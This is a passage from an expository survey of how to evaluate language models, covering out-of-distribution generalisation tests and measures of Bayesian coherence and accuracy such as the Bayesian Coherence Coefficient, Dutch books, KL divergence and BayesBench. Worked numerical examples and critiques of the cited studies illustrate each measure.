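The CLIP experiment in the previous section comes close to this. The version trained only on photographs scored 21.9 points lower on sketches than on photographs. The version trained on random web images scored 21.8 points higher on sketches than the photograph-only version did. Almost the whole gap therefore comes from novelty, since sketches are not much harder for a model that has seen some.

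If the second model had scored only 20% on sketches, against 17.8% for the first, the ordinary gap would have been the same, but novelty would explain only about two points of it. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for Brainfuck, which would require a model trained on a great deal of Brainfuck. Testers can approximate the control for a large model by fine-tuning a copy on the new data. The result is imperfect because the copy may learn shortcuts that work only on that test.

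### Do generalisation results generalise?

Even when a tester shows that novelty caused a low score, the result may apply to only one kind of novelty. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that does well on one shifted test set also does well on others (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*). They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They kept only the pairs in which the first sentence implies or contradicts the second, so guessing would score 50%.

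The study fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, an older open model, and three sizes of OLMo2, a newer one. Each model was trained on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI, a collection based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. The other collection and six more test sets served as out-of-distribution tests. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

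| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (ten genres) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE (general) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS (designed to defeat simple shortcuts) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (written by people to fool models) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (sentences with rearranged words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

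OPT and OLMo2 perform almost equally in distribution, but OPT generalises better by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 by 20 points on PAWS. A tester who used only one of these sets would therefore get the opposite ranking from a tester who used only the other. Difficulty can't explain this reversal, since both models were tested on the same sets. Across all the models, at least one did well on each test set, but every model did poorly on at least one set.

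Boglioni and colleagues also wanted to know whether scores on different test sets rise and fall together as training proceeds. A simple correlation would mislead, because a model that gets better at the task in general tends to improve on every test. They therefore computed a partial correlation, which removes the effect of in-distribution accuracy, in three steps:

1. At many points during fine-tuning, measure accuracy on the in-distribution test and on each shifted test.
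2. For each shifted test, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy to get a residual.
3. Correlate the residuals of one shifted test with those of another.

Suppose a training run has four checkpoints:

| In-distribution accuracy | Test A: actual (predicted) | Residual A | Test B: actual (predicted) | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
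| 60% | 53% (55%) | −2 | 54% (52%) | +2 |
| 70% | 62% (60%) | +2 | 54% (56%) | −2 |
| 80% | 67% (65%) | +2 | 58% (60%) | −2 |
| 90% | 68% (70%) | −2 | 66% (64%) | +2 |

The scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.72, but only because both tests depend on general skill at the task. Whenever the model does better on test A than that skill predicts, it does worse than predicted on test B, so the partial correlation controlling for skill is −1, and the 0.72 is not good evidence that the tests measure much the same thing.

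In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Some pairs of test sets had strong positive partial correlations in one model and negative ones in another. The correlations did not strengthen with model size, and training on MNLI gave similar results to training on SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two tests depends on the model and its training data, not only on the tests.

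Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. After training on 128 examples, every size of OPT scored between 46% and 53% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, which is close to guessing. Changes in such scores are largely random, so correlations between them can easily be positive in one model and negative in another. The method also measures only whether scores move together within one fine-tuning run, which doesn't directly show whether models that generalise well on one test tend to do so on others. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining.

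Even without the partial correlations, the accuracy figures show that a single out-of-distribution score is a poor summary of how well a model generalises. An average over several tests is better, but it depends on which tests are included. OLMo2 32B leads OPT 30B by 70% to 64% on average over the seven shifted sets, yet it would be the wrong choice for science questions. Testers should therefore report each shift separately, next to the in-distribution score. If a bank finds that its assistant still protects account details when customers write in Welsh, it has learned little about requests hidden in computer code and needs to test those too.

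## Bayesian updating as consistency with the model's own probabilities

One way to test Bayesian updating is to obtain a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior, and check whether they satisfy Bayes' rule. The tester needs neither the training data nor the correct answer. Tests of generalisation, by contrast, are hard to interpret when developers keep their training data secret.

Take the driver whose car won't start. Suppose a model gives a flat battery a probability of 60%. It also estimates that the headlights would be bright in 5% of cases with a flat battery and in 90% of cases with some other fault. Once the model learns that the headlights are bright, its posterior should be:

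0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.077

If the model answers 30% instead, its probabilities are incoherent, so at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the car's fault is. An answer of 7.7% would make them coherent, but they could all still be wrong.

This approach assumes little about what goes on inside a model. *BASIL* (2025), which tests whether models defer too much to users' opinions, uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model reports and does not assume that they match any internal state.

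### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, start from the odds form of Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms gives:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

The left side is the observed update, the change in the model's log odds. The right side is the expected update, which follows from the model's own likelihoods. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two across many pieces of evidence.

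In one of their examples, the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers to read "social observers". The model reads three separate texts, each after an opening line about literature:

| Quantity | Text the model reads | Continuation whose probability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | My favourite author is | Jane Austen |
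| Likelihood | My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading | social observers |
| Posterior | I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is | Jane Austen |

The tester does the same for Shakespeare. Comparing two authors at a time avoids summing probabilities over every possible author.

Suppose the model's prior is 2% for Austen and 4% for Shakespeare, and "social observers" is three times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The odds of Austen over Shakespeare should rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so the expected update is log 3, or 1.10. If the posterior is 3% for Austen and 4% for Shakespeare, the odds have risen only to 0.75, and the observed update is log 1.5, or 0.41, which is in the right direction but too small.

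GPT-4o wrote the test material, which covers ten categories. Each category has at least five hypotheses, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening lines, giving 6,460 comparisons in total. Imran and colleagues ran them on pretrained models from five families, without fine-tuning. Each row of the table goes from a small model to a large one in the same family. The update gradient is the slope of the best-fit line for observed updates against expected ones, and direction agreement is the share of comparisons in which the observed and expected updates have the same sign.

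| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient | Direction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
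| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The BCC also rose with scores on six benchmarks, and the relationship was significant for four of them. This adds little, because benchmark scores also rise with model size, as Kearns found.

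Perfect updating would give a gradient of 1, but every gradient in the table is below 0.5, so the models under-update. Scatter also flattens a fitted line, so they under-update by less than the gradients suggest. In an ordinary regression, the gradient equals the correlation between expected and observed updates multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. For the largest Qwen model, observed updates vary about 65% as much as expected ones.

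Imran and colleagues do not settle what causes under-updating, but they found that the gradient was lowest for the least probable evidence. Noise may explain part of this. The likelihood of a long, unusual sentence depends on many incidental word choices, and noise in the expected updates lowers the gradient even if the model updates correctly.

Even a perfect predictor of text might not reach a BCC of 1. The likelihood comes from text that names the author before a description, while the posterior comes from text that names the author after it. People may write these two kinds of text for different reasons. For instance, someone who has just named a favourite author may then explain the choice, which makes a fitting description more probable.

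### Correlation or error

In an earlier abstract for the same project, Imran and colleagues reported the opposite result, that larger models were less coherent. They had used the Bayesian Coherence Error, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. A simple example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose the expected updates for two models are 1, 2 and 3:

| | Model A | Model B |
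|---|---|---|
| Observed updates | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mean error | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error | 2.29 | 0.25 |

Model A's updates are always proportional to the evidence but only 30% as large as they should be. Model B's updates are less regular but much closer to the right size. A therefore scores better on correlation, while B scores better on both kinds of error.

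In an appendix to the later version, Imran and colleagues explain why they abandoned the error measure. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero and it counts as perfectly coherent, even though its predictions are uninformative. More generally, models with vague predictions get lower errors. They confirmed this by changing the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even without changing its weights. The BCC changed much less than the error did.

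They suspect that the same bias explains why another team found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suppose a small model has expected updates of 1, 2 and 3, and a large one has expected updates of 2, 4 and 6 because it distinguishes the hypotheses more sharply. If both update half as much as they should, the large model has twice the mean error, even though both under-update by the same proportion.

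This is a good reason to reject the raw error, but the correlation hides under-updating altogether. A relative error avoids both problems:

relative error = mean of (expected − observed)² / mean of expected²

A model that never changes its beliefs has a relative error of 1, a perfect updater has a relative error of 0, and the measure is undefined for a model with no expected updates. Model A scores 0.49 and Model B 0.05. If the average updates are close to zero, the relative error is approximately 1 − 2g + (g/r)², where g is the gradient and r is the correlation. By this estimate, the larger model has the lower relative error in all five families. The estimate falls from 0.84 to 0.65 in GPT-2 and from 0.56 to 0.46 in Qwen 2.5. The trend towards greater coherence therefore still holds when the size of the updates is taken into account.

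Another defect of the correlation is that it depends on which hypothesis comes first in each pair. If the tester swaps the two hypotheses in Model B's second comparison, the expected update becomes −2 and the observed one −1.5. The correlation then rises from 0.87 to 1, although the model's beliefs are the same. Counting each pair in both orders removes this dependence and gives a correlation of 0.98. The effect of order is probably small across thousands of comparisons, but it could matter in a small test.

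### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for £0.60, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance that someone other than a Democrat would. A person who bought both tickets, for £0.50 and £0.55, would pay £1.05 and get back £1 whoever won.

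A set of probabilities allows a Dutch book only if it breaks the basic rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three requirements:

- Normalisation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- Monotonicity: an event can't be less probable than a narrower event that implies it.
- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

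Gemini broke monotonicity when it gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Someone who bet at these prices could buy the $140 ticket for £0.90 and sell the $150 ticket for £0.80:

| Lowest close in 2026 | Gain on the $140 ticket | Gain on the $150 ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $140 | +£0.10 | −£0.20 | −£0.10 |
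| From $140 to just under $150 | −£0.90 | −£0.20 | −£1.10 |
| $150 or more | −£0.90 | +£0.80 | −£0.10 |

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each requirement. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked related questions in a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs that they use in every conversation.

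The difference between the two settings is large, but the figure for separate conversations probably overstates the incoherence. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the same question could get different answers on different attempts. Any deviation counted as a violation, however small. A monotonicity scenario contained six thresholds and failed if any two answers were in the wrong order. If each neighbouring pair had an independent 10% chance of being reversed, 41% of such scenarios would fail. Asking the same question twice in separate conversations would show how much of the incoherence is random variation.

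One extensionality scenario is also faulty. It treats courts "blocking" new restrictions on postal ballots as the same event as courts "striking them down", but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down. Those estimates are reasonable, but the test counted them as a violation.

Coherence within a conversation can also come from arithmetic. If a model's earlier answer of 35% is in its context, it can give 65% for the opposite event by subtracting, without drawing on any internal estimate of the event's probability. Such coherence is still useful to someone who needs a consistent set of forecasts.

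A graded measure distinguishes trivial violations from serious ones, whereas a yes-or-no count gives them equal weight. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's probabilities are from the nearest coherent set. At most 0.21% of the cases it examined were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments. If the same idea were applied to normalisation, Gemini's election forecasts of 50% and 55% would each fall by 2.5 points, to 47.5% and 52.5%. Its forecasts for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, 35% that it would happen by September 2026 and 88% that it would not, would each fall by 11.5 points.

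The three requirements apply to probabilities held at one time, so meeting them doesn't show that a model revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues tested belief revision in other experiments, in which models did much better when they could reason before answering.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

When a model states its likelihoods in words, extreme answers can make its coherence hard to score. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated a human reasoning study on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after being told that one of the two recently performed surgery. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses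 perform surgery.

In 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. This puts zero in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is infinite and Bayes' rule requires a posterior of 100%. A second study asked about pilots and flight attendants, and the evidence was a conversation with air traffic control. There, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, but only 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3% of Claude's were 95% or higher. The people in the original hospital study tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery, so Bayes' rule allowed them a posterior below 100%.

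The order of the questions also affected the posteriors. In the hospital study, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it estimated the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last. Asking for likelihoods first may create some of the coherence that the test is meant to detect.

Whether a model makes a serious error by giving 95% when Bayes' rule requires 100% depends on the measure. Vitali and Banaji consider such differences minute in practice, and this one is only five percentage points. In log odds, the error is infinite and the BCC can't be calculated. The KL divergence is 0.05 nats if the tester treats 100% as correct and scores the model's 95% against it, but infinite if she treats 95% as correct and scores 100% against it.

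Rounding may explain the zeros but not the whole discrepancy. Suppose a model gives a prior of 67% that the man is the doctor and estimates that 60% of doctors perform surgery. If its 0% for nurses is 0.4% rounded down, the posterior should still be 99.7%. A posterior of 95% would be coherent only if the model's estimate for nurses were about 6%.

Extreme priors cause a similar problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that a model starting at 100% can't go higher, so supporting evidence can't show whether it updates. Testers should report such cases separately. They could also let models give answers such as "1 in 10,000", because very small probabilities are harder to express in whole percentages.

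### When exact updating gives worse answers

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure incoherence by the information processing gap, which builds on work by the statistician Arnold Zellner. Zellner treated an update as a procedure that takes in the information in a prior and some evidence and produces a posterior. By his measure, Bayes' rule loses none of this information and every other procedure loses some. The loss is a KL divergence:

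gap = sum over hypotheses of q × log(q / b)

Here q is the model's posterior for a hypothesis, and b is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. In the car example, q is 0.3 for a flat battery and b is 0.077, so the gap is 0.21 nats. According to *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026), however, the special status of Bayes' rule here depends on how one chooses to measure information.

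Chen and colleagues compared several ways in which a model can take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities misrepresent the world, so calculating correctly with them gives poor answers.

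In the car example, suppose that 25% of cars in this situation have a flat battery, because drivers often misjudge how bright their headlights are. The model's incoherent answer of 30% then has a lower expected log loss (0.57) than the coherent answer of 7.7% (0.70), so forcing the model to obey Bayes' rule would make its diagnoses worse. The direct answer may draw on knowledge that the model's stated likelihoods leave out.

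However, incoherent updates can also leave a model less accurate than before. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent...* (2025) found large departures from Bayes' rule, and the models' priors were often more accurate than their posteriors, even though the models had extra information by then. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a posterior can be more accurate than one calculated exactly from bad likelihoods and still be less accurate than the prior.

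Chen and colleagues also recommend the gap as a diagnostic for larger systems that use a language model to make inferences, which seems to be its best use. A large gap with good answers suggests that the stated likelihoods need correcting, while a small gap with bad answers suggests that the update is sound but its inputs are wrong.

### Training a model to update

Developers can also train models to behave more like Bayesian reasoners. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes Bayesian fine-tuning, a method from Google that trains a language model to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian program.

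*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained in this way to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then sees which one the user chooses. The user gives each feature a hidden weight between −1 and 1 and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. For example, if the user takes a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one, the ideal program gives more probability to preferences in which price matters more than stops.

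They compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. One had learned to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations and the other to predict the users' actual choices:

| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian program | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement if choices followed exactly from internal beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Correct response to an implanted belief (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |

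For the second row, Tsvilodub and colleagues used a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the language model's beliefs about the user from its activations. They then calculated which flight would be best given those beliefs. Recommending that flight improved the Bayesian-trained model's result by only 2 points, so its own recommendations were already close to the best possible given its beliefs. The other model's result improved by 9 points, which suggests that it had relevant information it did not fully use.

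For the third row, they altered the activations to implant a belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model usually responded correctly. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect, so the implanted belief seems to have caused the changes. When the model trained on actual choices received beliefs taken from the Bayesian-trained one, its score rose from 52% to 61%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

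These experiments extend the idea of coherence from a model's probabilities to its choices. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the Bayesian program's recommendations were exactly what one of the models had been trained to copy. The other two rows are more informative about how the model works. But the task is narrow, and showing that Bayesian fine-tuning would also improve a model's diagnosis of a car would require a separate test of generalisation.

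Without such training, models often fail to act on their own beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to recover the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B while the models played games with hidden information. In one game, a model had to infer an opponent's fixed strategy from past moves. The recovered beliefs were mostly more accurate than the ones the models stated, but they became less coherent over many rounds. Choosing the best move given the recovered beliefs would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

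Conversely, a model could act faithfully on its stated probabilities and still fail every test of coherence, because its beliefs may not obey the rules of probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold such beliefs.

### Coherent but wrong

A coherent model can be wrong about everything, which is the obvious objection to all these measures. Suppose a model's probabilities for headlights are backwards, so that it assigns a 90% probability to bright headlights if the battery is flat and 5% if it isn't. If its prior for a flat battery is 60%, Bayes' rule raises this to 96% when the headlights are bright. The model's information processing gap is then zero and nobody can make a Dutch book against it, but a driver who relied on it would buy a battery she probably doesn't need.

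A model can be coherent without giving useful probabilities. If it answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, and two descriptions of the same event always get the same probability. Its likelihoods are equal under every hypothesis, so Bayes' rule leaves its probabilities unchanged. Training a model only for coherence could reward this behaviour.

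Coherence is therefore better for finding errors than for ruling them out. If a model's prior, likelihoods and posterior don't fit together, at least one of them is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. This makes coherence useful for testing forecasts about 2028, which nobody can check yet. Where answers are available, testers should report accuracy and how far the model's probabilities moved alongside coherence, so that a model that always outputs 50% doesn't look good.

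The objection matters more to someone who wants to rely on a model than to someone who wants to predict it. The model that is wrong about headlights would diagnose car faults badly, but its diagnoses would still be predictable.

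## Bayesian updating as agreement with a known posterior

A model's probabilities can be coherent and still wrong, so a second kind of test compares them with the correct ones. The tester can calculate the correct probabilities by designing the process that produces the evidence. For example, if the tester sets how common each kind of coin is and how often each kind lands heads, they can calculate the exact probability that a coin is of each kind after a run of flips. These probabilities form the reference posterior, and the model's score is the distance between its own probabilities and that posterior.

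### A reference and two distances

Suppose a machine makes coins of every possible bias, from those that never land heads to those that always do, and all biases are equally common. This is a uniform prior. After h heads in n flips of one coin, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the next flip lands heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

After 7 heads in 10 flips, the answer is 8/12, or 0.667. It is a little below the observed share of 0.7 because the prior still has some influence after only ten flips.

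The reference answer depends on the process that produced the coin as well as on the flips. After 3 heads in 10 flips, a uniform prior gives a probability of 4/12, or 0.333, that the next flip is heads. If every coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, as in the opening section, this coin is almost certainly fair and the probability is 0.506. A tester who doesn't tell the model which process applies may therefore mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

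Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the differences between the reference probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

TVD = ½ × sum over outcomes of |p − q|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. KL divergence weighs the differences by their logarithms:

KL = sum over outcomes of p × log(p / q)

For the coin with a reference of 0.667, the two distances are:

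| Model's probability of heads | TVD | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | Infinite |

With two outcomes, TVD is the difference in the probability of heads. It is almost the same whether a model gives tails a probability of 0.001 or zero, whereas KL divergence penalises near-certainty heavily. KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. With the model's probabilities first, as in the information processing gap of the previous section, the answer of 0.9 scores 0.15 instead of 0.20.

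### Learning a coin's bias

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model and rescaled them to add up to 1. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, every model favoured heads before it had seen any flips. Stating in the prompt how often the coin lands heads made little difference to models without fine-tuning, which generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

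Actual flips worked better than a description. Three flips in the prompt brought Llama's predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, but some error remained even after 100 flips. The true bias is a stricter standard than the posterior, because some early error is unavoidable even with exact Bayesian updating. If a coin lands heads 20% of the time, an exact Bayesian program with a uniform prior is still off by 0.12 on average after three flips.

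To look at the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues switched coins halfway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. They described each model's predictions with running counts of heads and tails, both of which shrink by a factor γ (gamma) before the new flip is added:

heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise γ × heads

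tails ← γ × tails + 1 if the flip is tails, otherwise γ × tails

prediction = heads / (heads + tails)

With γ = 1, every flip counts equally, which is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin that never changes. With a smaller γ, older flips count for less, and the total evidence behind a prediction levels off at the equivalent of 1 / (1 − γ) flips. The table shows the best-fitting values of γ, with that total in brackets.

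| Model | γ without fine-tuning | γ after fine-tuning on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 flips) | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule with a slight discount on old evidence, and that most of their errors come from poor priors. Several of these discounts are more than slight. The fine-tuned Llama bases its predictions on the equivalent of two flips, although each bias lasted for 50. A model that relies on so few flips can't learn that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, because each new flip changes its prediction too much. Some forgetting is still sensible if the coin might change, which the prompt did not rule out.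 The paper also reports that fine-tuned models generally forget faster, which is true of Gemma and Llama but not of Mistral.

### BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, extended this kind of test to conversations. They gave seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) one piece of evidence at a time and asked multiple-choice questions along the way. They read the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters, and rotated the letters between options so that a preference for "A" would cancel out.

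| Environment | Evidence | What the model must infer | What it must predict | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 100 flips | The coin's bias | The next flip | Exact posterior |
| Film ratings | 50 ratings by one viewer | Which of four types the viewer is | The viewer's rating of another film | Exact posterior |
| Social judgement | A personal conflict, told in 5 to 10 parts | What happened, apart from how the person tells it | Whether an online forum blamed the person | The forum's verdict |
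| Medical triage | A patient's symptoms, told in 5 to 8 parts | The condition and the patient's way of describing it | One of four levels of urgency | The dataset's label |

Only the coin and the film ratings have a reference posterior, because nobody can calculate the exact probability of a sentence about a family quarrel.

As flips accumulated, the models' predictions for coins with biases of 25%, 50% and 75% moved apart, more clearly in larger models. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the reference probability of heads is 76/102, or 74.5%. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%.

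The prompt mentioned only "an unknown bias", so the models had no reason to assume a uniform prior. Someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair, as firmly as if they had seen nine heads and nine tails, would put the next head at 57% after 7 heads in 10 flips, compared with the reference of 67%. An early answer close to 50% can therefore be reasonable. After 100 flips this prior matters much less (71% against 74.5%), so it doesn't justify a small model's answer that is still near 50%. An answer that overshoots the reference is even further from the 71% this prior gives.

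The overshooting may come partly from how the question was posed. The models had to predict the next flip with a single letter, and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. The probability a model gives to a letter may therefore reflect its choice of the best guess more than its belief about how often the coin lands heads. Samanta and colleagues connect the overshooting with earlier findings that fine-tuning makes models overconfident.

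The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. Qwen 2.5 3B was off by 26 percentage points on average when it received one flip per message, about 15 when it received ten, and 18 when it received all 100 together. The prompt stated the running totals each time, so the model did not have to count the flips.

**Film ratings.** Samanta and colleagues sorted real viewers into four types, such as fans of dark thrillers and fans of family films. They replaced titles and genres with labels like "Item 14" and "Feature D" so that a model could not use prior knowledge of the films. The prompt gave each type's share of viewers and average rating for each of the 50 films. The table shows the models' average distance from the reference for the viewer's type and for the rating of the extra film.

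| Model | TVD for the viewer's type | TVD for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Larger models inferred the type better, but their rating predictions were further from the reference. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring a hidden quantity and using it. The ratings are weaker evidence for such a gap than they seem, for two reasons.

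The reference uses information that the models lacked. It draws on each type's full distribution of ratings, while the prompt gave only averages, so Samanta and colleagues call it an upper bound. The prompt also omitted the types' ratings of the extra film, to stop models from looking up the answer. A model had to guess those ratings from films with similar features, so it could not have calculated the reference even if it was certain of the viewer's type.

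TVD also favours vague answers here. Suppose the reference probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%, giving an average of 3.65 stars. A model that gives every rating 20% has a TVD of only 0.25, although its average of 3 stars is off by 0.65. A model that is certain of four stars has a TVD of 0.65, but its average is off by only 0.35. The small models' low TVD may therefore reflect vagueness, and the large models' high TVD may reflect the same overconfidence as with the coins.

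Some models predicted ratings better when Samanta and colleagues put the model's own best guess about the viewer's type into the prompt. This is better evidence that these models had not fully used what they had inferred, but the gains were modest and uneven.

**Social judgement.** The stories came from 100 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A model either read a neutral account of the facts or advised a simulated user who told the same story neutrally, with self-blame or defensively. The models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault when they were advising the user than when they only read the facts. This bias was strongest early on, and the larger models reduced it as more evidence arrived.

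The user's style did not significantly change the final verdicts, but it did change the models' replies, so a tester who looked only at the verdicts would miss the effect. With self-blaming users, models argued against warranted self-blame in 6% to 20% of their turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles.

In the medical triage task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis they had found themselves. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%. Yet the error in their urgency ratings stayed roughly flat as evidence came in. For several models, the error fell when the prompt stated the style that the model itself had inferred, so these models evidently had useful information that they did not fully use. This result supports the claimed gap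 better than the film ratings do.

Even with accurate patients, the models often rated urgent cases as emergencies, with error rates of 54% to 95%. This may be deliberate caution, because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. But larger models also moved cases from "observation" down to "routine", which caution can't explain.

### When the prompt contains the whole problem

The prompt in ProteinWorld, an environment built by Filbry and colleagues, completely describes the process behind the evidence, whereas models in BayesBench had to guess part of it. A program generates eight types of protein, eight measurable attributes and six experiments, and a language model supplies made-up names. The tested model receives the prior, all the probability distributions and the results so far, and it must state the probability of each type. There are five such worlds, and each of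 the eight types is the right answer once in each world, which gives 40 runs of up to six experiments.

In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. The attribute follows a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the type of protein, so a model only has to put the result into the formula for each curve and rescale the answers to sum to 1. In an example with four proteins and equal priors, an experiment gives −1.47. At that value, the height of the curve is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two proteins. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%.

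Without its reasoning mode, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%. It ranked the two correctly but gave the wrong probabilities, with a TVD of 0.32 and a KL divergence of 0.32. With reasoning, its answer matched the reference to three decimal places.

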